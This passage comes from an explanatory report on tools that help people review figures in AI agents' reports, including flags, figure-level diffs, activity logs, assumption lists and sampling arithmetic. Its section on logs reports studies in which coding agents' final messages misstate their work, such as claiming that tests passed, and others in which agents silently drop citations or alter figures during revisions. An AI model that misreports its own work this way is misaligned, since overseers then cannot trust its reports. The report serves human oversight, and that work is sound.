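A flagged figure has a 14% chance of being wrong, almost three times the report's average of 5%. But an unflagged figure has a 3.8% chance, which is not much below average. A reviewer who reads only the flagged figures will miss the errors in Castell's revenue and the freight companies' headcount. If they reject Orland's rate and accept everything else, two of the 59 accepted figures will be wrong, a false trust rate of 3.4%.

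How much the flags help depends on what the reviewer does with the rest of the ten minutes. The following averages assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong figure on checking it:

| Time per check | Figures checked | Wrong figures found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The seven flagged figures only | 1.0 |
| 20 seconds | 30 at random, ignoring the flags | 1.5 |
| 20 seconds | The seven flagged figures, then 23 others at random | 1.9 |
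| 2 minutes | Five at random, ignoring the flags | 0.25 |
| 2 minutes | Five of the seven flagged figures | 0.7 |

When checks are slow, the flags nearly triple the number of errors found, because the reviewer couldn't have checked many figures anyway. When checks are quick, a reviewer who stops after the flagged figures finds fewer errors than one who had no flags and used the full ten minutes. It is therefore safer for reviewers to start with the flagged figures than to check only those.

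False alarms may also lead the reviewer to stop checking the flags. If the reviewer checks the seven flagged figures in random order, there is a 57% chance that the first three are all correct. After three false alarms, the flags may seem worthless, although one of the remaining four figures is wrong.

Mei and colleagues recommend that future tools make clear what they have and have not checked. The example report could put "not checked against the filings" beside any figure that no software has compared with its source, flagged or not. None of these experiments tested such a label, and reviewers might soon ignore it if it appeared 60 times. A single line at the top with the number of unchecked figures would take less effort to read.

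## Diff views and comparisons between versions

An agent's report often goes through several versions before someone approves it. When a reviewer asks for a correction, most of the figures in the new version are ones they have already seen. A *diff view* shows what changed between two versions of a text or table, so the reviewer doesn't have to reread everything else. It doesn't show whether the content is correct, so a figure that is wrong in both versions appears as unchanged, like a correct one.

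### What each comparison can reveal

| Documents compared | What the comparison can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A report and its previous version | Figures, conditions and citations that the agent changed or dropped while revising | Any error already in the previous version |
| A person's draft and an agent's edits to it | Everything the agent added or altered | The person's own mistakes, and whether an addition is true |
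| Two independent compilations of the same sources | Figures that only one compilation got wrong, or that each got wrong differently | Errors that both compilations share |

In the example report, a diff would show the error in Castell Freight's revenue if the agent had changed a person's correct figure of $388 million to $412 million, but not if the agent wrote $412 million in its first version and kept it in the second.

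Most diff views line up the words of two texts and mark the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. This works well for small edits. If only "388" becomes "412", the reviewer sees one marked word. If the agent also rewrites the sentence as "Castell Freight took in $412 million in 2025", most of the words are marked, and the reviewer can easily miss the changed figure.

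### Revisions that damage the rest of the report

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, had five research agents write reports and then revise them. Each question came with an expert's list of points that a good report should cover. An AI judge scored every point before and after the revision, which gives

break rate = points whose score fell / points the report had at least partly covered

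The agents made more than 90% of the requested edits, but they also damaged other parts of the reports. When the feedback asked for one missing point, they broke an average of 31% of the points they had already covered. When it asked only for a format change, such as adding a summary at the top, they broke 21%, although the content didn't need to change. Across all kinds of feedback, the best agent broke an average of 16% and the worst 28%.

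Some agents also lost citations when they revised their reports. When OpenAI's agent was asked for one missing point, the average number of claims with a supporting citation in its reports fell from 20.6 to 11.4. When Perplexity's agent was told only to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the new versions had no citations. DR Tulu, an open agent, lost hardly any supported claims, so the loss isn't inevitable.

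Agents also undid their own corrections. The second version of the reports by Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests, but the fourth satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to that point. A reviewer who gets Castell's revenue corrected in one round can't assume it will stay correct.

Chen and colleagues cut the break rate of OpenAI's agent from about 30% to 16% by turning the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, and to 11% by giving the revision to a separate model. Neither remedy stopped the loss of citation support. The agents also broke less when they received several requests at once, so sending corrections together is probably better than sending them one at a time.

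The break rate counts points of content, so it doesn't show how often a revision changes a number. The agents also ran on older, mostly small models. A stronger OpenAI model still broke 19% of points after content requests, but the team could afford to test it on only ten questions.

Another experiment is more relevant to altered values. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville asked models to edit a document and then reverse the edit in a fresh session. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merged them. A perfect model would restore the original. The three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost 3% to 6% of the content after two edits and an average of 25% after 20.

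About 80% of the damage came from occasional severe failures rather than a steady build-up of small ones, so two clean revisions give a reviewer little assurance about the third. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into content they kept, which is harder to notice without a diff. The tasks were large restructuring jobs, much more demanding than fixing one revenue figure. Newer models may also do better, as scores for OpenAI's models rose from 15% to 72% in 16 months.

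An agent can damage a file without changing its visible text. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with office files, and the best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 67%. Agents repeatedly broke formulas or turned structured objects into plain text. Suppose the freight companies' total is a formula and the agent replaces it with a typed number. The page looks the same, but the total no longer changes when someone corrects a headcount. A diff of a report should therefore compare formulas and links as well as words.

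### Warn, verify and audit

When an agent edits a person's draft, the riskiest edits are those that add facts. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, introduced a way to single these out in a text editor called InkSync. Instead of returning a rewritten document, the model returns a list of edits, each with the original words, the replacement and a label for whether the replacement adds new information. The editor shows each edit in place, and the author accepts or dismisses it. It then handles new information in three stages:

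1. **Warn.** An edit labelled as new information carries a warning that nobody has verified it.
2. **Verify.** The author can ask for search queries that would settle the matter, open them in a search engine and mark the edit as verified, incorrect or not sure.
3. **Audit.** A separate view of the finished document highlights all the surviving text that came from the model, in yellow if it added information and grey if it didn't. A passage turns green, red or orange once someone has given a verdict.

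GPT-4 labels new information accurately. The team took 200 edits, half of them labelled as new information, and classified them by hand without seeing the labels. Their classifications matched GPT-4's on 97.5% of the edits, and the five disagreements were borderline cases. GPT-4 only had to judge whether an edit went beyond the draft, which is much easier than judging whether it was true. However, the drafts were emails about holidays. In a report on company filings, an edit could move $412 million from a sentence about 2024 to one about 2025, and a model might not count that as new information.

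In the main test, 35 office workers customised sales emails for a travel agency while the system deliberately suggested false facts about half the time. They kept 23.4% of the false edits out of the email without warnings or search queries, and 43.5% with them. When someone also audited the email afterwards, the two stages together stopped or caught 73%. Each verification took 44 seconds on average.

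In *Beyond the Chat*, the number of errors accepted per email fell from 2.3 to 1.7 with the verification step, or by about a quarter. The introduction describes this as a 44% reduction, but 43.5% is the share of false edits that people blocked. Practice may also explain part of the drop if everyone did the tasks in the order listed. False suggestions were so common that people had good reason to stay suspicious, which a reviewer does not have when only three of 60 figures are wrong.

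More recent editors have kept the idea of approving each change. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that applies an AI edit only after the author has seen the original on the left and the marked changes on the right. It also saves every accepted version with a label, so that authors can compare or restore it. Twelve students rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.75 for Google Docs with Gemini. These ratings reflect how the tools felt to use. The study did not measure whether the students noticed wrong edits, and many handed most of the editing to the assistant.

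### Two compilations of the same sources

Medical researchers have long used independent compilation to catch errors. A systematic review gathers many studies, and someone has to copy the numbers from each into a table. In *double data extraction*, two people do this separately and then resolve any differences between their tables. It takes less work to have one person fill in the table and another check it.

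*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found only one study, covering 30 clinical trials, that compared double extraction with checked single extraction. Double extraction led to fewer errors but took an average of 49 minutes longer. The size of the benefit is unclear because the article describes the 21.7% reduction as a risk difference in the text but as a relative difference in the table. If 30% of entries in checked tables had errors, double extraction would lower that to about 8% if the figure is a risk difference, but only to about 23% if it is relative. The combined medical results were nearly the same with either method. Mathes and colleagues call the evidence weak and suggest saving double extraction for the data that the conclusions depend on. The same compromise makes sense for a compiled report.

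Compiling a second table independently may catch more errors than checking the first, partly because a checker who sees an answer may look only for confirmation. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table that people had compiled from ten sources and asked a language model to check it. The model missed two swapped columns and some swapped rows, which left 40 cells with data under the wrong heading or source. It even gave page numbers for the wrong entries. A second table compiled from scratch would have differed in those cells unless it contained the same swaps. The researchers didn't test this, though, and newer models may be better checkers.

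A second agent makes double extraction far cheaper than a second person does. How much it catches depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes, since two identical wrong figures look like agreement. The share of errors that a comparison leaves hidden is

hidden share = figures both get wrong with the same value / figures at least one gets wrong

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for pairs of models. Suppose a second agent compiles the example report's 60 figures:

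| Figure | First agent | Second agent | Filings | Does the comparison show a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orland Packaging, customer retention | 94% | Not found | Not reported | Yes |
| Nine freight companies, employees | 48,300 | 43,100 | 43,100 | Yes |
| Halden Foods, employees | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,900 | Yes, but the first agent was right |
| Castell Freight, revenue | $412 million | $412 million | $388 million | No |

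At least one agent is wrong about each of four figures. Both give the same wrong value for one of the four, so the hidden share is 25%. The agents disagree on the other three, which the reviewer can look up in a minute at 20 seconds each, finding two of the report's three errors. The reviewer will miss the third, Castell's revenue, which now looks more reliable than before because both agents agree on it.

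Rerunning the same model is the weakest version of this check. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models extract measurements and their experimental conditions from 18 papers, five times each. On average, 4.4% of the items were wrong in all five runs and another 19.2% in some of them. About 11% of the items in a typical run were wrong, so roughly 40% of a run's errors were in items the model got wrong every time. A rerun could still expose some of these errors if the model gave a different wrong value.

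The models also made more errors on context than on numbers. By one count, they found the two binding constants in at least 99% of cases but identified the protein preparation the constants belonged to in only 81%. Other results in the paper put accuracy on the constants at 93% to 97%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A comparison of two compilations therefore needs to cover the entity, period and unit as well as the value.

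Comparing a human-made table with the output of several models can reveal errors in the table. Romanov and colleagues found wrong temperatures, misplaced magnesium values and a faulty conversion factor in their own reference data because almost all the models disagreed with it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) argues that when two models agree with each other but not with the human data, the human data may well be wrong.

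Different models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more when both were wrong. More accurate models did too, so the two most accurate agents may not be the best pair to compare.

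These tests had only a few possible wrong answers. A model that invents a retention rate could pick almost any number, so two models are less likely to invent the same one. Misattribution is closer to multiple choice, since an income statement with two columns has one likely wrong answer. Calculation errors seem to overlap only partly. On 500 calculation tasks in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the answer patterns of five older models had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65.

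The second compilation should therefore come from another developer's model and start from the original filings, not from the first agent's notes. It should also use different software to convert the PDFs, because two unrelated models will both misread a table if the conversion has moved its headings. Both agents need the same list of figures to find. Otherwise, the reviewer would spend the ten minutes on differences that aren't errors. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that current models copy numbers from tables reliably and differ mainly in which rows they include and how they name them.

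### A figure-level diff

A diff for a reviewer of figures should match them by company, measure, period and unit, whatever the wording around them. Suppose the reviewer has asked the agent to correct Castell's revenue and shorten the section on freight. The diff could look like this:

| Figure | Old value | New value | Source in the new version | Reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castell Freight, revenue, 2025 | $412 million | $388 million | Castell's filing, page 48, row "Revenue", column "2025" | Reviewer's request: the old value was for 2024 |
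| Brandt Lines, employees, end of 2025 | 5,200 | Removed | – | Reviewer's request: shorten the section on freight |
| Halden Foods, employees, end of 2025 | 1,900 | 1,090 | Halden's filing, no location | **No request** |
| Halden Foods, revenue growth, 2025 | 6% | 6% | **Citation removed** | **No request** |

*56 figures unchanged*

The two rows about Halden Foods deserve attention first, because nobody asked for those changes. The last row is included because it lost its citation, although its value is the same. A diff that compared only numbers would miss that, as well as a lost condition such as "at constant exchange rates", so the diff needs to compare citations and conditions too.

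Software should fill in the last column by linking each change to the request that prompted it, because a model that writes the reasons itself can give a plausible reason for a mistake. The link doesn't prove that a change is right, since an agent can make a wrong change while carrying out a legitimate request.

Checking four rows at 20 seconds each takes 80 seconds, which should suit a tired reviewer, but there is no direct evidence for this. The InkSync tasks lasted about six minutes each, and the revision experiments had no human reviewers. TreeWriter's sessions lasted two and a half hours, long enough to tire people, but the study measured participants' opinions and workload, not the errors they caught. None of these studies tested a table of changed figures like this one.

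The line under the table is probably the biggest danger, because a reviewer in a hurry may take "unchanged" to mean "already checked". The 56 unchanged figures include Orland's invented retention rate and the wrong freight total. If someone has compared only 12 of the 56 with the filings, the line should read "56 figures unchanged, 44 of them never checked".

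## Activity logs and lists of assumptions

A diff shows how a report changed, but not how the agent arrived at its figures. A reviewer can trace that in an *activity log*, which records the searches the agent ran, the pages it opened and its other steps. A *list of assumptions* is much shorter. A full list gives the requirements the answer must meet, what the agent assumed, and what it looked for but couldn't find.

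An agent might search Orland Packaging's filing for a customer retention rate, find none, and still put 94% in the report. The failed search would take up perhaps three lines out of thousands in the activity log, but the list of assumptions would have a single entry for it, "Orland Packaging: no retention rate found", which a reviewer could compare with the report's figure in seconds.

### Recorded logs and written accounts

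Software can record each action as the agent takes it. The agent may also write its own account of the work, and that account can be wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared recorded actions with agents' final messages in 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. A typical session had 59 recorded actions, but the final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to 9% of the actions. In one session, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although the log showed only text searches of the test files. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan instead of the actions. If research agents do the same, one that planned to read 40 filings and skipped three might still report reading all 40.

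The recorded log is more reliable but hard to use. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an overnight run in which an agent produces 166 reports and drops four of six model families. Their tool draws such a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. Fourteen researchers rated the agent's decisions as clearer and their own workload as lower with this tool than with an ordinary chat and file display. These ratings don't show whether the researchers would catch more errors. According to *InterDeepResearch* (2026), commercial research tools usually display only a simplified and incomplete record, and some users had trouble connecting a result in the report to the steps behind it.

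### What people miss in a log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that three items were in a shopping cart when there were only two.

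The aquarium task also depended on choices that nobody had specified. Prices varied by day, and residents of Washington State paid different prices. The agent assumed the family weren't residents. Two participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed assumptions and requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The researchers made all three by hand, and participants could always open the full log.

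| | Flowchart | Linked citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right about correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The top row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the differences may come from the tasks. Participants took longer with requirements and assumptions, which matters to a reviewer with a fixed amount of time. At these speeds, and with two wrong answers for every correct one, as in the study, people would catch about 0.5 errors in ten minutes with citations or requirements, and 0.4 with the flowchart. The times include thinking aloud, so real reviewers would probably be faster with all three.

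### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that an overview of the steps can hide mistakes in carrying them out. A flowchart for Castell Freight's revenue would show the agent opening the filing, finding the income statement and copying the revenue, as a careful analyst would. It would look the same whether the agent copied $388 million from the 2025 column or $412 million from the 2024 column.

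*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* suggests a similar reason, which is that readers infer an answer is right because the model's reasoning resembles a human expert's. Participants in its experiment accepted 47% of wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, and 54% when they saw no explanation. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance. A list of assumptions could still help in the way the arguments against may have, by giving readers specific reasons to doubt the answer.

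People aren't always cautious when they know an AI is missing information. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, but they still agreed with it more often when they saw a brief account of its reasoning (81.3%) than when they saw none (77.3%).

Hiding the process also causes problems, because participants in the second Magentic-UI study felt lost without it. One said that the list of requirements left the context "very torn apart". Participants went back to the full log eight times with the list, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Seeing the steps also helped some participants find errors. One realised from the sequence of decisions that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. A list therefore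 works better if each entry links to the relevant lines of the log.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study tested an interface with such links. The interface showed the requirements and assumptions next to the log, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary log for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

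The paper reports the results as *Hedges' g*, which measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = (new average − old average) / standard deviation × correction for small samples

For example, participants who recognised a wrong answer took 41.2 seconds less on average with the new interface. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the individual times were, was 61.7 seconds. Dividing the average change by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and multiplying by the correction, about 0.97 here, gives −0.65. By the paper's cutoffs, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whatever the sign.

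| | Ordinary log | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The first two intervals include zero, so the new interface may have made no difference to speed or accuracy. The third interval only just excludes zero.

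By our calculation from the paper's averages, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the detection rate didn't change. Accuracy rose slightly because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface. With the new interface, participants were more confident when they missed an error (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2).

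Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this confidence. The researchers had ticked every requirement that the agent logged as met, so a false tick could hide an unmet requirement. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants were often highly confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign, but they readily identified faulty code when a test visibly failed. An entry for missing data likewise makes a problem visible.

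### A list for the example report

A good list for the 60 figures could include these entries:

| Type | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Every annual figure is for 2025 | **One mismatch:** Castell Freight's revenue is from the column "2024" |
| Requirement | Every total counts each company once | **Not met:** the freight total has ten headcounts for nine companies |
| Assumption | Brandt Lines and Brandt Lines Holding are different companies | Affects the freight total |
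| Assumption | Headcounts include part-time employees | Affects all headcounts |
| Assumption | The average exchange rate for 2025 applies to revenue in other currencies | Affects four revenue figures |
| Missing data | Orland Packaging's customer retention rate | **Not found in the filing**, but the report gives 94% |

This version exposes all three errors, but only because software filled in the status of the two requirements. An agent working alone would probably produce a less useful list.

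The agent is most likely to report the missing retention rate, because it can list the failed search, as with the youth ticket price. If it wrote 94% without searching, it would have no failed search to list. Software could still add the entry by looking for figures with no recorded location in a filing.

A list of assumptions is less certain to expose the error in the freight total. The assumption about Brandt Lines would lead a reviewer to the duplicate, but the agent can list it only if it has noticed the two similar names. In that case, it might well have corrected the total of 48,300 itself. Counting the inputs works even if the agent missed the similar names.

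The agent is unlikely to expose the error in Castell's revenue. Its notes already list $412 million as the revenue for 2025, so it would mark the first requirement as met and make the wrong figure look more reliable.

### Assumptions the agent leaves out

Agents often don't recognise that they are making an assumption. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the period, the place or a technical term from research questions, then gave the incomplete questions to three agents. When all the important details were missing, between 48% and 93% of responses, depending on the agent and question set, showed no sign that the agent had noticed. For the two agents that cited sources, the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. A reviewer could therefore check every citation and still approve an answer to the wrong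 question.

In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers in which the agent noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when the gap is serious. If so, a stated assumption is a good reason to check the figures that depend on it.

A short list may also reflect which model wrote the report more than how many assumptions the report makes. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared 18 models on everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, except for some smaller versions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them out. In one example, a travel plan assumes the user has a car, which someone who relies on public transport might discover only after booking a room.

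Readers are poor at noticing omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI explanation each of a moral judgement. Participants reported an error in 39% of explanations with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. A reviewer is likely to have the same difficulty noticing an assumption that isn't on the list, although judging a moral argument is very different from checking a revenue figure.

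Software can recover some of the missing entries. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that compares an analyst's code with the written report to find *silent decisions*, which are choices that appear in the code but not in the report. The same comparison could reveal which exchange rate the agent used in the example report. Such choices can change the result. The paper cites a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

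Some assumptions don't appear in code or in a log. If a filing gives the average number of employees over the year and the agent reads it as the number at year-end, the log shows only that the agent opened the right page. It could help to make the agent fill in a form for every figure, with fixed questions such as which year the figure covers, how each company counts employees and which companies belong in each total. Software could mark the blanks. None of these studies tested such a form, and an agent could still fill it in wrongly.

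The person who commissions the report can also settle some assumptions before the agent starts. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked it when the agent asked clarifying questions, and two preferred to get them all at once. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that lets people inspect and change each step as it works. Participants found errors that, according to the paper, a later review would have missed. But someone has to be present throughout, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating 40 filings to an agent. Answering three or four questions at the start takes only a few minutes, and the answers can go on the list as requirements for the reviewer to check.

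## Choosing which figures to check

Even at 20 seconds each, the reviewer of the example report has time to check only 30 of its 60 figures. They have to decide which 30 to check, and what to conclude about the rest if those 30 are correct.

### What a partial check can establish

Suppose the reviewer picks ten of the 60 figures at random. Three of the 60 are wrong, and the sample can miss all of them. There are 50 figures outside the sample, so the first wrong figure is outside it with a probability of 50/60. If it is, 49 of the other 59 places are also outside, and after that 48 of 58. The chance of missing all three is

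50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 = 0.57

so the chance of including at least one is 43%. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the general formula for *b* checks on *n* claims, of which *f* are wrong:

chance of missing every error = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

Here C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*.

The reviewer can also check a wrong figure and miss the error. The next table shows how much this matters. It uses the detection rates estimated earlier from the experiment by Irons and colleagues, which were 81% for people who saw source passages and 40% for people who saw only an AI explanation.

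| Figures checked at random | Chance of catching an error if the reviewer recognises all of them | With passages (81%) | With explanations (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 43% | 36% | 19% |
| 20 | 71% | 62% | 35% |
| 30 | 88% | 79% | 49% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 78% |

Someone who checks half of the report using passages is about as likely to catch an error as someone who checks all of it using explanations.

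If the sample turns up nothing, the reviewer wants to know how likely it is that the whole report is correct. Bańka and Chudziak call this the *predictive value of pass*. They assume that a report either has no errors or has a known number of them. Let *p* be the chance, before any checking, that it has none, and *q* the chance that the sample misses every error. Then

predictive value of pass = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

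Suppose a reviewer thinks the example report is equally likely to have no errors or three. If it has three, the chance that ten checks all come back clean is 0.57. After ten clean checks, the reviewer would therefore put the chance of no errors at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.57), or 64%. Reaching 80% takes 22 clean checks, and 90% takes 31.

Longer reports need more checks. If a report is equally likely to contain two errors or none, a reviewer who finds no errors needs to check five of ten claims to be 80% confident that it contains none, but 40 of 80. Bańka and Chudziak also simulated adding correct claims to a report with two false ones. As the total grew from ten to 80, the chance that five checks missed both errors rose from 22% to 88%. Their simulated checker never made a mistake, so the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well human reviewers would do. It is still a good reason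 to cut figures that nobody needs. If the client doesn't need 30 of the correct figures in the example report, cutting them would raise the chance that ten random checks include an error from 43% to 72%.

### How large an error rate remains plausible

A reviewer may have no idea how many errors to expect. They can instead ask how high the agent's error rate could be, given that *n* random checks found nothing wrong. The usual limit is the rate *r* at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

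(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Medical researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30.

| Clean checks | Exact limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
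| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

These limits apply to an agent that keeps producing figures. For a single report of 60 figures, the reviewer can calculate the limit more exactly, because the checked figures are no longer in doubt. At the same level of confidence, up to 14 of the other 50 figures could still be wrong after ten clean checks, and up to four of the other 30 after 30 clean checks. All these limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only 81% of errors, the 9.5% in the table becomes about 12%.

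A single review includes too few checks to lower the upper limit on the error rate very far, but recorded results can be combined across reports. If ten random checks on each of ten reports found no errors, the 100 checks together would put the limit at 3%. The reports would have to be of the same kind and come from the same agent, and the count should restart when the developer changes the model.

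### When checking everything pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a trade of time now against time later. The title refers to an efficiency engineer who shaved with two razors at once, saved 44 seconds and lost two minutes bandaging his throat. In Lijo's example, a brief contains nine figures, each takes three minutes to look up, and an error that escapes takes ten hours to put right:

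break-even error rate = (9 × 3 minutes) / 600 minutes = 4.5%

If the chance of an error in the brief is above 4.5%, checking all nine figures saves more time than it takes. This threshold applies to the whole brief, so it isn't comparable with the example report's 5%, which is the share of figures that are wrong. The calculation assumes that a full check always finds the error. If it did so only 81% of the time, the break-even rate would be 5.6%.

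A full check of the example report's 60 figures takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. If an escaped error takes ten hours to put right, the check saves time on average when the chance of an error in the report is above 3.3%. An agent that gets 5% of figures wrong will make at least one error in 95% of reports this long, and three errors on average. Even if each error took only ten minutes to put right, fixing three would take longer than the full check. Without source passages, each figure takes two minutes to check and the whole report takes two hours, which still saves time if each of the three errors would take more than 40 minutes to fix. By this reckoning, the reviewer's mistake is accepting a ten-minute limit. The limit persists partly because it saves the reviewer time, while the client usually bears the consequences of missed errors.

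In the paper's more general model, the reviewer chooses how long to search and knows how often the agent is wrong. As the agent improves, this reviewer checks less, and errors keep escaping at the same rate until the agent is good enough to leave unchecked. Until then, a better agent saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Quicker checks do reduce the number of errors that escape, which is a strong argument for investing in formats. However, Lijo found that the exact result fails under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors.

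### An AI reviewer with limited lookups

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, based on filings from after Claude's training. Each brief had either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or another company. The reviewer had a tool that displayed one line of a company's accounts at a time.

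With one lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have found. With three it caught 48%, and with nine, enough to see every line, it caught all of them. Some errors were visible in the brief itself, such as a figure copied from another company, which made the same number appear twice. The reviewer caught 89% of these copied figures, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. A person can look for repeated numbers in a few seconds, and doing so could also expose the duplicate in the freight companies' headcount.

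When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it nearly always looked up all nine lines or none. Its instructions included the costs from the break-even calculation, and it switched from none to all near the break-even rate. Lijo then told it that 3% of briefs contained an error when 30% did. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. A warning that the 3% was unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

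Lijo acknowledges that the experiment can't show how people would behave. The model followed costs given in its instructions, while few human reviewers ever calculate such costs. It doesn't get tired, and it corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, whereas people often fail to do so even with the evidence in front of them. The study also had almost no errors at the lowest error rates, where the low-prevalence effect would matter most for people. For AI reviewers, the lesson is to require a fixed number of lookups and to leave the drafting agent's track record out of the instructions.

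### By consequence, by risk or at random

A reviewer who can't check every figure could start with those that would do the most harm if wrong, start with those that software rates as most doubtful, or pick at random.

A reviewer can start with the most consequential figures. This needs no software, and the conference reviewers Fang and colleagues interviewed said they check citations this way. If the client is thinking of buying Castell Freight, the reviewer would start with Castell's revenue. But nobody would ever check the minor figures, so an agent could get many of them wrong for months.

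Prominent figures can also be more likely than average to be wrong, because reports often feature the largest or fastest-growing item, and a gross error can put an item at the top. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a database of measurements taken from scientific papers. When 5% of the values were wrong, errors made up 39% of the 20 largest values. Many of the simulated errors were off by a factor of ten or more, so the effect may be weaker for company revenues, but the highest growth rate in a report is still a sensible figure to check.

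Ordering by machine-assigned risk clearly beats chance. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had three small open models answer numerical questions about company filings and ranked the answers from most to least doubtful. Reading the most doubtful 20% would find these shares of the wrong answers:

| How the software ranked the answers | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer was true | 32–37% |
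| That judgement combined with token probabilities | 38% |
| A detector trained on the model's internal activity | 38–45% |

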